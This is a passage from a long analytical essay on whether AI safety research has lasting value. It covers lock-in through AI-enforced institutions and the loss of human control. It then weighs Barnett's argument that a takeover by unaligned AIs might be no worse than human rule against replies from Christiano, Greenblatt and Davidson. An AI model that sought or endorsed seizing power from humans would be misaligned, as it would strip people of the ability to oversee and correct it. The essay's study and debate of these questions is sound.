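In Tarsney's example, the state that has to last is the existence of any civilization. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilization in place, so applying the model to takeover requires a different state, such as control by humans or by successors they have chosen. The later loss of control that Barnett expects is then an erasing event. If it typically came within a few centuries, few stars would be settled first, and most effects would not survive the thousand years before the model's count starts. At a rate of 1 in 100 per year, only about one in 22,000 effects would last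 that long.

Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions fade faster than reductions in existential risk, because later generations can reverse them or make the same changes themselves. It is hard to judge how long the effects of AI safety research would last, because an AI takeover might be as permanent as extinction, but the values that developers give to today's AI models may last only until the next model.

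A constant rate can also be misleading when nobody knows the rate. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that r is 1 in 100 and a 50 percent chance that it is 1 in 100 million. The average is about 1 in 200, which makes it seem that effects last a couple of centuries. But if the lower rate is correct, an effect will almost certainly last a million years, so the overall chance that it lasts that long is just under 50 percent.

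For this reason, small chances of great stability dominate Tarsney's results. Even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that both humanity settles space and r is as low as 1 in a million, the safety grant is worth 47 times as much as the health grant. Whether people should act on chances that small is a separate problem in decision theory. Estimates of persistence depend much less on the average rate of erasing events than on the chance that those events nearly stop, which is the chance of lock-in.

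### How lock-in could happen

Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But even successful rulers die, and they cannot choose what their successors will believe.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could remove these limits. People could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss, and build AGI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This argument concerns technical feasibility and doesn't establish how likely anyone is to do it.

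In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world might make its constitution last forever. It would train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, ensure that every military and police robot obeys it, and keep copies of the AI in many places. Because an AI that keeps learning might slowly change its goals, the government would regularly start up the original version to check the newer ones. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

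Keeping several copies makes accidental loss very unlikely. If each of ten copies had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and the government replaced any that failed, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. Over a trillion years, the total chance would be about one in 100 million. Computers can also compare copies to find and repair small errors in the data. But this calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and one war might destroy them all. Copying also preserves any mistake in the original goals. Even an AI with perfectly preserved goals might apply them in unexpected ways in circumstances its designers didn't foresee.

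People could come to last as long as their institutions. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers might also design new people and AIs to agree with them, and would then hardly need surveillance. Some people might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

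This kind of lock-in can happen without a dictator. A democracy that designed its children and its AIs to share its moral views could lose the progress that comes from new generations seeing things differently.

Wars and rivalries have ended many political systems, so lock-in is easier if one group becomes far more powerful than the rest. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects that AI progress could become fast enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Rivals could also achieve lock-in together. Two countries might agree to a treaty and build AIs to enforce it, if each could check what the other's AIs would do.

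Rulers could start with temporary control and extend it. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity." If each stage is twice as long as the last, 27 stages add up to more than a billion years. A government with a 95 percent chance of surviving each stage would have a 25 percent chance of surviving all of them. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, the overall chance would be one in 134 million. The same arithmetic applies to a free society that keeps improving its defenses against AI takeover.

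Early claims on space might last too. If settled star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Auctioning the systems would still favor whoever was richest at the time. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the galaxies they could reach, would probably take only as much energy as the sun gives off in minutes or hours. MacAskill therefore thinks the claims could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to speed up technology.

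One country might get a large head start in space. In a 2026 discussion for Forethought, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson considered whether the United States could shut out its rivals. SpaceX could give it around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals might fight back, for instance by jamming. They would probably also have years to build their own rockets before anyone could claim another star, so an early lead in launch capacity is weak evidence for lock-in on a cosmic scale.

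MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future, making the range of ways it could turn out a good deal narrower. He attributes most of this narrowing to events other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgment, and it is not an estimate of the chance that preventing a takeover would have a lasting effect. But someone who broadly agreed with it would find it hard to put that chance anywhere near as low as one in 22 million.

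MacAskill agrees with Barnett that if nobody can predictably influence the values of a future civilization, there is no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover. But MacAskill thinks it would be odd to have a view about whether AIs or humans should run the future and no view about whether the United States or China should dominate it. Someone who supports safety research for its long-run effects should therefore also consider other events that could settle who holds power.

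### Competition, selection and drift

The historical record gives much weaker support for lock-in. One of the best examples in MacAskill's Forethought essay is the US Constitution, which has helped preserve a modified form of its framers' liberal values for about 250 years, but a billion years is four million times as long.

Competition can change who has influence even if nobody seizes power. In June 2026 the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed with Patel what would happen if some humans or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. Their preferences could end up shaping the far future, because those who save more gradually come to own more. Suppose savers who reinvest nearly everything start with 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 5 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 percent. They would own half of all wealth after about 160 years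 and 98 percent after 300.

A society could prevent every AI takeover and still end up with an economy that mostly serves those most willing to save. The same could happen after a takeover if the AIs competed with each other. If both paths led to the same kind of owner with the same values, safety research now would make no lasting difference, however stable the final result. Lock-in is therefore not enough for an effect to last, because what people do today must also affect which values get locked in.

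Taxes or limits on ownership could prevent this outcome, or lock-in might come first. If AI led to lock-in within 50 years, savers who needed 160 years to own half of everything would be too late. But AI could also speed up the competition. If the savers' wealth grew by 30 percent a year and everyone else's by 20 percent, the savers would own half after 57 years.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values are likely to change a great deal in any case. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. As he paraphrases them, even if we know how evolution or training shaped a mind, we can predict little about what it will want in different conditions. Evolution shaped human minds, so the same argument is a reason to worry about what humans will want in a very different future.

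In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims, that AIs will be more like people today than safety researchers fear and that future humans will be less like people today. If Hanson is right about both, preventing a takeover would keep humans in charge without preserving most of what people care about now. The first claim is about how good or bad AI values would be, but the second affects whether the values preserved by preventing a takeover would last, even if AI values would be terrible.

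Hanson also expects cultures to change for the worse. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he thinks the world has far fewer distinct cultures than it used to, and that wealth and peace now keep nearly all of them alive even if their customs serve them badly. He also thinks activism and competition for status make customs change quickly. The main remaining selection pressure is that some cultures have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a sign of the problem.

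Drift is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary cultural change will preserve today's values for a million years. It is a weaker reason to doubt lock-in, because people able to design their successors could stop the drift. Anyone who shared Hanson's fears would want to stop it, though they might lock in bad values by doing so.

Faster change could also make it harder to tell which actions will have good effects. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Barnett's essay, suggested that how far ahead people can foresee depends more on how much the world changes than on how many years pass. If the economy grew ten times as fast, people who can now foresee a few decades ahead might foresee only a few years. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. But someone who knows that history will settle still may not know how to steer it toward a good outcome.

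Some broad outcomes may be easier to predict than details. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, imagined going back five million years and being told that humans would come to exist. A person told this could foresee little of human history, but could reasonably guess that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. This supports the modest claim that very capable AIs could take control and keep it, but it does not help predict how human values would change if humans stayed in charge.

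### What should change the estimate

The chance of persistence is easier to estimate in three parts:

1. Lock-in happens at some point.
2. If people prevent a takeover now, human values still have a decisive influence when it happens.
3. If people do not prevent a takeover now, the world does not end up with equally good values anyway.

If these steps have probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent, each conditional on the ones before it, the chance of persistence is 3 percent. If each has a probability of only 1 percent, the chance is one in a million. Even then, if an AI-run future were worth half as much as a human one, the safety grant in the first table would have 22 times the long-run value of the acceleration grant, before counting side effects. Anyone who rejects the long-run case for safety because its effects fade therefore has to give at least one of these steps an extremely low probability,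 or refuse to rely on such small probabilities.

The first part should rise if AI systems can train their successors without changing their goals. Researchers could test this by having a model help train a second, the second help train a third, and so on, then comparing the last model's behavior with the first's. If small changes built up even when researchers used the original model to look for them, exact copying of goals would look less realistic. Reliable methods for reading a model's goals from its internal workings would be evidence for lock-in, because countries could use them to check AI-enforced treaties.

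The second part depends partly on whether safety methods keep working as models become more capable. If each generation of AI is harder to control than the last, Barnett's prediction of a later loss of control becomes more plausible. If safety research done by AIs keeps pace, the yearly risk could fall. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10 percent in the first century. If it stays at 10 percent in each later century, human control has about a one-in-38,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. If it halves every century, human control has an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely.

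Evidence that values converge would lower the third part. Researchers could give AIs different values, let them compete for resources over many rounds, and see whether the survivors end up pursuing similar things. If they do, starting values matter less, whether they are human or AI values. If the groups that start with the most resources keep their lead and their values, early choices matter more.

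Historians could help assess lock-in by measuring how often an institution that has lasted a given number of years goes on to last twice as long. If constitutions, churches and endowed foundations do so about half the time, AI would have to make institutions far more stable than they have ever been to give them even a 1 percent chance of getting through all 27 stages described above, since that requires a success rate of about 84 percent at each stage.

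## Valuing a future run by AI instead of humans

Preventing an AI takeover could change who runs the world for a billion years without doing any lasting good, because the AIs might have run it equally well. Earlier examples assumed, for illustration, that a future run by AIs would be worth half as much as one run by humans. Some people who have thought hard about the question think it would be worth far less than that, and others think it could be worth more than a human-run future.

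Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety ahead of speed assumes a catastrophe that destroys nearly all future value. An asteroid that killed everyone might do this by leaving no civilization behind. AIs that killed everyone, however, would probably still exist afterwards and could settle the same galaxies humans would have settled. If AIs replaced humans in this way, the long-run loss would be only the difference in value between the two civilizations.

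The word "human" can hide this distinction. Greaves and MacAskill use it for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By their definition, AIs might kill every living person without causing human extinction. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks why the "us" in warnings that AI may kill us all could not include superintelligent AI systems. That question is hard to answer about the far future, though people alive at the time would find it easy.

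### Barnett's charge of species bias

In 2025 Barnett argued that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI is less utilitarian than it looks. His argument has five steps:

1. The usual case says that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in its chance justifies a long delay.
2. An AI takeover would leave an AI civilization, which could spread across the universe.
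3. An impartial utilitarian gives equal weight to equal wellbeing, whether humans or AIs have it.
4. Supporters of delay have given little evidence that an AI civilization would contain less wellbeing than a human one.
5. The usual case must therefore rest on something else, which Barnett thinks is a preference for the human species as a category.

Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to the ordinary turnover of generations. Everyone alive today will die anyway, and people with different values will take over. He still thinks it would be a disaster for the people alive if AIs killed them, but he would weigh that risk against the deaths that earlier AI could prevent.

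He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on other grounds, for example that AIs would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering. He complains that people rarely make these arguments in detail. That criticism is fair, but it does not establish the fifth step. Someone who assumes that AIs would fill the galaxies with worthless machinery may be wrong about AI without having any special attachment to the human species.

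The second step can also fail. Today's AI systems need people to run power stations, mine metals and make chips. If somebody used AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone before robots could do this work, the computers would soon stop too, and the result would be much like an asteroid strike. An AI that planned to take over would have a reason to wait until it could keep itself running without people, so this kind of catastrophe is more likely to come from human misuse or war.

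Greenblatt thinks the loss of both humans and AIs is a small part of existential risk, but even a small part can matter a great deal. Suppose that one AI catastrophe in ten permanently ends civilization, and that after the other nine, AIs create as much value as humans would have. The average catastrophe then destroys a tenth of the future's value. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would gain a thousandth of that value, as much as avoiding a delay of 5 million years.

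### Whether AIs would be conscious

Under hedonistic utilitarianism, only experiences matter, so a galaxy of unconscious machines would have no value. Barnett thinks advanced AIs would probably be conscious whether or not they shared human preferences. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved twice, it may not be rare. The essay also mentions global workspace theory, which holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once, a condition that doesn't require a biological brain.

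The octopus is better evidence about consciousness in animals than in software, because octopuses, like humans, have neurons and evolved bodies that they had to keep alive. Philosophers and scientists also disagree about which theory of consciousness is right.

Even knowing whether AIs would be conscious might not favor either future. If humans stayed in charge, AIs would probably still do most of the work and make up most of the population. Barnett argues that economic efficiency would determine whether those working AIs were conscious, and that its effect would be much the same whoever was in charge. If so, the two futures would differ mainly in what their rulers deliberately chose to create.

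Conscious AIs might also suffer. Pain evolved in animals because it guides behavior well, and a commenter on a 2018 essay by Christiano suggested that a superintelligent AI might build worker systems that feel pain for the same reason. An AI with no empathy and no need to cooperate with anyone would have little reason to stop their suffering, and the resulting future could be worse than an empty universe.

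Humans might also cause vast suffering. They already raise billions of animals in factory farms, and Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that it would be extremely hard to create AIs that deserve moral consideration without either endangering humanity or mistreating the AIs. The risk of vast suffering is a reason to prefer human control only if humans are more likely than AIs to notice the suffering and care about it.

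Christiano's essay separates two questions that people often confuse: whether an AI can suffer or flourish, and whether the world would be good if the AI got what it wanted. An AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible ruler. For example, a single happy AI that turned a galaxy into unconscious factories would add one happy mind and waste the rest of the galaxy. Christiano thinks an AI's wishes matter much more for the long run than its experiences do. He worries that companies will be able to make AIs that seem sympathetic, and that people will then trust those AIs with the future for the wrong reason.

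### What AIs would do with the galaxies

Barnett expects AIs to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable, because developers train them on human writing. Even an AI with a strange goal might enjoy achieving it. He sees no great moral difference between a person's desire for a luxury watch and an AI's desire for a paperclip, if getting the object satisfies a conscious being.

He also thinks AIs could easily match humans at promoting wellbeing. Few people are total utilitarians, and apart from having children, people create conscious beings mostly to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. Many would rather preserve wild habitats than replace them with data centers full of happy AIs. AIs that cared less about wilderness might produce more wellbeing.

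Greenblatt replied in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that nearly all the value in the future would come from people or AIs who set out to create it. A computer designed to run wonderful lives could produce far more wellbeing than one designed to run a factory, even if the factory's software happened to be conscious. What most people want would therefore matter less than what altruists want. Suppose altruists who want to create good lives hold 10 percent of the world's resources, and everyone else wants status. The status-seekers may compete for land on Earth or the prettiest stars, so the altruists could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

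Barnett answered that selfish pleasure counts as much as pleasure an altruist creates. Greenblatt agreed that it counts, but thought there would be too little of it. About 10 billion selfish people could enjoy themselves enormously and still use the universe very inefficiently, unless they also wanted to create more people.

This leaves the question of whether AIs would produce fewer altruists than humans do. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered with a simple model in which there are a million possible sets of values. Humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own, and AIs with unintended goals hold a random selection from the million. If every set held in a civilization gets equal influence, Shah's values get a thousandth of the influence in the human future and, on average, a millionth in the AI future, because the AIs probably do not hold them at all.

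The model gives this result because it assumes that good values are rare among possible minds. Barnett thinks the wish to create happy lives is simple enough for many kinds of minds to arrive at. Suppose that nearly all value comes from those who have this wish, and that they control 1 percent of resources in the human future. Nobody has measured their share in either future, but if it is also 1 percent in the AI future, the two are equally good. If it is 0.01 percent, the AI future is worth a hundredth as much, and if it is 2 percent, twice as much.

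How developers train AIs is some evidence about how valuable a future run by them would be. Christiano objected to comparing AIs to children, because companies are an equally good comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread across the universe, maximizing some version of profit. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how training could lead to a similar outcome. Developers increasingly train AIs on tasks such as programming, with software scoring the results. This could produce AIs that love well-organized code, want progress every minute and hate to see a project fall behind schedule. Such AIs might use much of the future for things with no value to humans. Davidson still expects them to create a lot that humans would value, because developers also train them to be helpful and honest.

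An AI that has seized power is also likely to have worse values than a typical AI. Suppose 80 percent of advanced AIs would have decent values, and that each of these would have a 5 percent chance of seizing power, while each of the others would have a 50 percent chance. Only 29 percent of takeovers would then be by AIs with decent values. Davidson thinks the real effect is smaller, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and cooperation than on its long-term goals.

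Davidson leans toward thinking that a takeover by one person or a small group would be worse than a takeover by AIs, because people who seize power are more likely than AIs to be vengeful or sadistic. This compares AIs with dictators, so it does not show that AIs would do better than a free society. But the expected value of a human-run future is an average over all the ways humans might stay in charge, including dictatorships.

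### Whether ignorance makes the futures equal

A commenter said that Barnett had given no evidence that AIs would do as well as humans. Barnett replied that an AI civilization could be much better or much worse, so he would suspend judgment. This is a good reply to someone who assumes humans would do better, but suspending judgment is different from estimating that the two futures are equally valuable.

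Giving equal odds to an AI future being better or worse than a human one leads to inconsistent estimates of their relative value. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth twice as much as the human one or half as much. On average, it is worth 125 percent of the human future. But measured against the AI future, the human future is also worth 125 percent on average. Determining which is better requires estimating how much good each would contain, not only the ratio between them.

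Several commenters thought there was evidence in favor of humans. One argued that people can only judge what is good by their own values, and that future humans are likely to share those values because they will share present people's genes and culture. Barnett asked whose values these were, since people disagree with each other and each generation disagrees with the last. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how arbitrary the argument sounds. He also noted that AIs will inherit human culture through training.

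Disagreement among humans weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because people with very different politics still mostly want friendship, pleasure and freedom from pain. The argument depends mainly on how much of this AIs would keep. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that superintelligent AI would have values nothing like our own. It also says that humanity should build superintelligence someday, so the position is hard to explain as loyalty to biology.

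Christiano gives a reason to prefer human control even if we don't know which future is better. Humans who stay in charge can study the question and hand over power later, but AIs that have seized power may never give it back. Suppose the AI future is equally likely to be worth 150 percent or 50 percent of the human one, for an average of 100 percent. If humans could find out which and would hand over power in the better case, keeping control would be worth 125 percent on average. If they would hand it over only one time in ten in that case, keeping control would be worth 102.5 percent. This advantage disappears if humans lock in their present values before they learn which future is better.

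Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that change their priorities in response to moral arguments, but only after aligning and thoroughly testing them. Safety research would make such a handover more likely to go well.

### Christiano's good successors

In a 2018 essay, Christiano asks which unaligned AIs (AIs that do not share human preferences) people should be willing to hand the universe to. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth zero, a future run by a good successor must be worth at least 90 percent as much as one with aligned AI.

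To show that some unaligned AIs might qualify, Christiano imagines simulating evolution until it produces a civilization, checking that its members are kind, and giving them control. They would have evolved much as humans did, so it is hard to see why their future would be much worse than ours. If all kind civilizations did this, they would in effect trade places with each other and avoid the risk of extinction. Christiano calls the idea "completely insane" and does not propose trying it. It shows that sharing human preferences may not be necessary for a good future, but it is little evidence about AIs produced by commercial training.

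He guessed that if people failed to align AIs, AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost. He added that more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 percent. He still strongly preferred aligned AI, and saw good successors as a backup plan if alignment proved too hard.

Greenblatt made a similar estimate in a 2023 exchange with Barnett. He valued a future run by AIs that had taken over at 10 to 30 percent of one under human control, and a future run by aliens at 50 to 90 percent. He trusted aliens more because they would have evolved in circumstances somewhat like ours. Barnett found this bizarre, since aliens, unlike AIs, would never have learned from human writing.

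Barnett's own numbers in that exchange were not very favorable to AI takeover either. He rated aligned AI built tomorrow at 100, aligned AI in 100 years at 50, unaligned AI tomorrow at 15 and unaligned AI in 100 years at 25. On these figures, a 100-year delay that guaranteed alignment would be worthwhile if the chance of alignment without it was below about 41 percent. But he had not thought much about the exact numbers, and they include his special concern for people alive now, most of whom would be dead in 100 years. They are not his estimate of the right values for an impartial utilitarian.

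### How the answer depends on the moral theory

A hedonistic total utilitarian has to answer all the questions above, and could conclude that replacing humans with AIs would be an improvement. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that people with this view at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. It discusses work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which such minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep the rest. If that is possible, a human-led future could contain nearly all the bliss of an AI-run one, and a utilitarian would have much less reason to accept a takeover.

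Preference utilitarianism counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences. Barnett points out that AIs might then matter even if they were not conscious, which makes an AI future look better. Some of his critics doubt that an unconscious system's goals deserve any weight, since even a thermostat has a goal of a sort. The number of AIs would also matter, because a trillion AIs with their own projects would count as a trillion satisfied beings, while one AI that wanted a galaxy of paperclips might count as only one.

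On a person-affecting view, future AIs don't count because they don't exist yet, so it doesn't matter how good their civilization would be. A takeover is bad because of what it does to people alive now. Barnett therefore considers alignment research clearly valuable on this view, but thinks delay is probably harmful if the chance of extinction is below one in three. The waiting rule discussed earlier has no such fixed cutoff.

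Other people value humanity's continuation for its own sake, so they see replacement as a great loss even if the AIs are happy. Barnett calls this speciesist. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, but opposes replacement out of a preference for one's own kind, like people's preference for their own families.

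AI Frontiers defends a more formal version called Eigenism, in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. A commenter on the effective altruism forum objected that people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race, so the theory might excuse sexism and racism. Another argument for humanity's continuation is that people have inherited a great deal from earlier generations and may owe it to later ones not to give the world away.

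Barnett doubts that most people care much about the human species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets 100 years of utopia, then dies painlessly and is replaced by aliens. In the other, everyone gets two years of misery, then dies painfully and is replaced by new humans. Most people would probably choose the utopia. But the example varies both how well living people fare and who replaces them. A better test would give everyone alive the same 100 good years in both cases and vary only who came next.

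### Four values for the AI future

The table compares how a total utilitarian would value the one-in-a-million safety grant and the one-hour acceleration grant from earlier examples. It uses the 3 percent chance of persistence from the last section and leaves out side effects.

| Value of the AI future, compared with the human one | What a lasting takeover does to the future's value | Long-run value of the safety grant, compared with the acceleration grant |
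|---|---|---|
| 0% | Destroys all of it | 1.3 million times as much |
| 50% | Destroys half | 660,000 times as much |
| 100% | Nothing | Zero |
| 120% | Adds a fifth | A loss 260,000 times as large as the acceleration grant's gain |

The long-run benefit of safety research halves between the first two rows, but this hardly affects the comparison. The safety grant stays ahead until the AI future's value comes within about one part in 1.3 million of the human future's value. If the AI future is worth more than the human one, preventing a takeover makes the far future worse. If AIs would create so much suffering that their future was worth minus 50 percent of the human one, the safety grant would be worth 2 million times as much as the acceleration grant.

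Someone who is unsure what the AI future is worth should average the possible values, weighted by their probability. If all four values in the table are equally likely, the average is 67.5 percent of the human future's value, and the safety grant is worth about 430,000 times as much as the acceleration grant. If the only possibilities are 0 and 120 percent, the case for safety reverses when the chance of 120 percent is above five in six. If the higher value is instead 100 times that of the human future, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough to reverse it. For a reader who takes super-beneficiaries seriously, the comparison therefore depends on whether humans who stayed in charge would create them too.

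If a future run by AI is exactly 100 percent as valuable as one run by humans, the choice between the two grants depends on their other effects. If that future could hold 10²³ lives, reaching it an hour sooner would gain about 2.3 billion lives, while the safety grant would save at most about 8,000 people alive now in expectation. A total utilitarian would then choose acceleration.

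## Tracing side effects on risk and speed

The long-run comparisons so far left out each grant's side effects. An hour of acceleration might change the chance of a catastrophe, and a safety project might make AI arrive sooner. Either side effect could be larger than the intended effect.

### Why faster progress could make humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the pace of technological progress that minimizes existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They start from state risk, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, which continues whether or not anyone invents anything new.

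Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out the mathematics in an earlier version. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly danger at that level. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is e^(−X), where X is the danger added up over every level it passes through:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed of progress at A) dA

For example, a level with a danger of 0.1 percent a year adds 2 percent to X if humanity spends 20 years there, but only 1 percent if progress is twice as fast.

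Faster progress helps only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls toward zero. If it doesn't, a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. Stopping progress has the same result. If the risk stayed at 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall. As in Jones's model, when people get richer, they care more about staying alive than about buying more, so they give up more income for safety. In the 2024 simulation, existential risk is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

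In this model, humanity can survive only if each doubling of income is worth less than the one before, because otherwise people never become willing to pay enough for safety. The simulation also assumes that governments balance income and safety sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from this balance, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

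Faster progress may not reduce transition risk, the danger from each step to a new level of technology. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing them faster does not change the total. But faster progress may make each technology more dangerous, because people have less time to learn from the previous one.

The table uses invented figures for a stage of technology that takes 20 years at normal speed. State risk is 0.2 percent a year. Transition risk is 0.1 percent a year at normal speed, and rises in proportion to either speed or the square of speed.

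| Speed | Years in this stage | Total risk if transition risk is proportional to speed | Total risk if transition risk rises with the square of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40 | 10% | 9% |
| Normal | 20 | 6% | 6% |
| Double | 10 | 4% | 6% |
| Four times | 5 | 3% | 9% |

In the last column, the safest speed is about 1.4 times normal. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an essay on a business site, quotes the latest version of the paper, according to which there may be a limit to how fast progress can safely go, but the safest speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that slowing progress usually makes a catastrophe more likely. That doesn't follow from a safest speed above zero, which rules out a permanent halt as the safest choice. In this example, a society moving at four times normal speed would be safer if it slowed down.

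Good policy can make faster progress safer even when transition risk rises steeply. Testing sewage for new diseases costs about the same whether there are two dangerous biology experiments or twenty, so it does more good when many experiments happen at once. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model overstates how far one precaution can protect against many dangers.

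### Speeding up AI alone

The argument for speed assumes that everything that affects the danger advances together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while laws and safety tools improve on a fixed schedule. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe starts at 1 percent, and the laws and tools divide it by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5, the total chance reaches 86 percent within 10,000 years and eventually 100 percent.

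AI acceleration is more like this counterexample than like a general speeding-up of progress. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5 percent, and another year of preparation would lower it to 4 percent. Suppose too that other dangers add 0.1 percent a year until advanced AI ends them. Bringing AI forward by a year then raises the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points, or about one in a million for each hour. On these figures, the one-hour acceleration grant in earlier examples raises the chance of catastrophe by about as much as the safety grant lowers it.

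The result reverses if another year of preparation would lower the 5 percent risk by less than 0.1 percentage points. Acceleration would then make humanity safer. So a lot depends on which kind of preparation matters. Laws and treaties take years whatever AI can do, but the years before very advanced systems exist are worth less for safety research if, as Bostrom expects, that research goes much faster after that.

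### Clancy's returns to science

Clancy (2023) studied a similar choice for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science could also bring forward what Clancy calls "the time of perils", the period when small groups can engineer deadly viruses.

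In his model, ordinary disasters would make faster science a mistake only if the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 percent of people each year, or roughly 12 million at today's population. The forecasts he considers best are far lower. They come from a 2022 tournament in which about 170 superforecasters and subject experts debated existential risks. The median superforecaster gave a 4 percent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave about 10 percent.

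The chance of extinction can reverse the result. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the experts' figure, faster science is harmful if the future is worth more than 100 years of life at today's welfare. The superforecasters' figure would raise that threshold to around 14,000 years, all else equal. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters, but a longtermist who expects a billion-year future would be far above both thresholds. To support faster science, that person would need some reason to think it also prevents catastrophes, for example by shortening the time of perils.

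The order of discoveries also matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagined that in year 10 anyone could buy the parts for a dangerous genetic engineering tool, and a very capable AI would arrive that same year and explain how to stop its misuse. If better science policy brought only the tool forward to year 9, people would spend a year exposed to the tool without the AI's help. By the same reasoning, bringing the AI forward could save lives. But Clancy also worries that AI will teach small groups skills that now take years to learn in a laboratory, so a less capable AI might instead lead to an earlier attack.

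This is an argument for differential progress, which Christiano also favored. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research. This is harder with technologies whose uses are not yet known. Clancy points out that video games created demand for chips that do many calculations at once, and those chips later made large language models possible. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that any attempt to separate useful technology from harmful technology would probably fail within a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is near, even a few years of separation could be valuable.

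### How a delay could help or backfire

A delay makes AI much safer only if somebody uses the time well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a race between a leading country and a follower six months behind. With illustrative, pessimistic inputs, the model puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race. The chance falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, but only to 71 percent if it uses its computing power to serve customers during the pause.

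In this model, safety research also helps without a pause. If the leader keeps developing at full speed but moves computing power from customers to safety until safety has a quarter of the total, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This gives nearly half the benefit of the 12-month pause without delaying advanced AI, although customers get less service.

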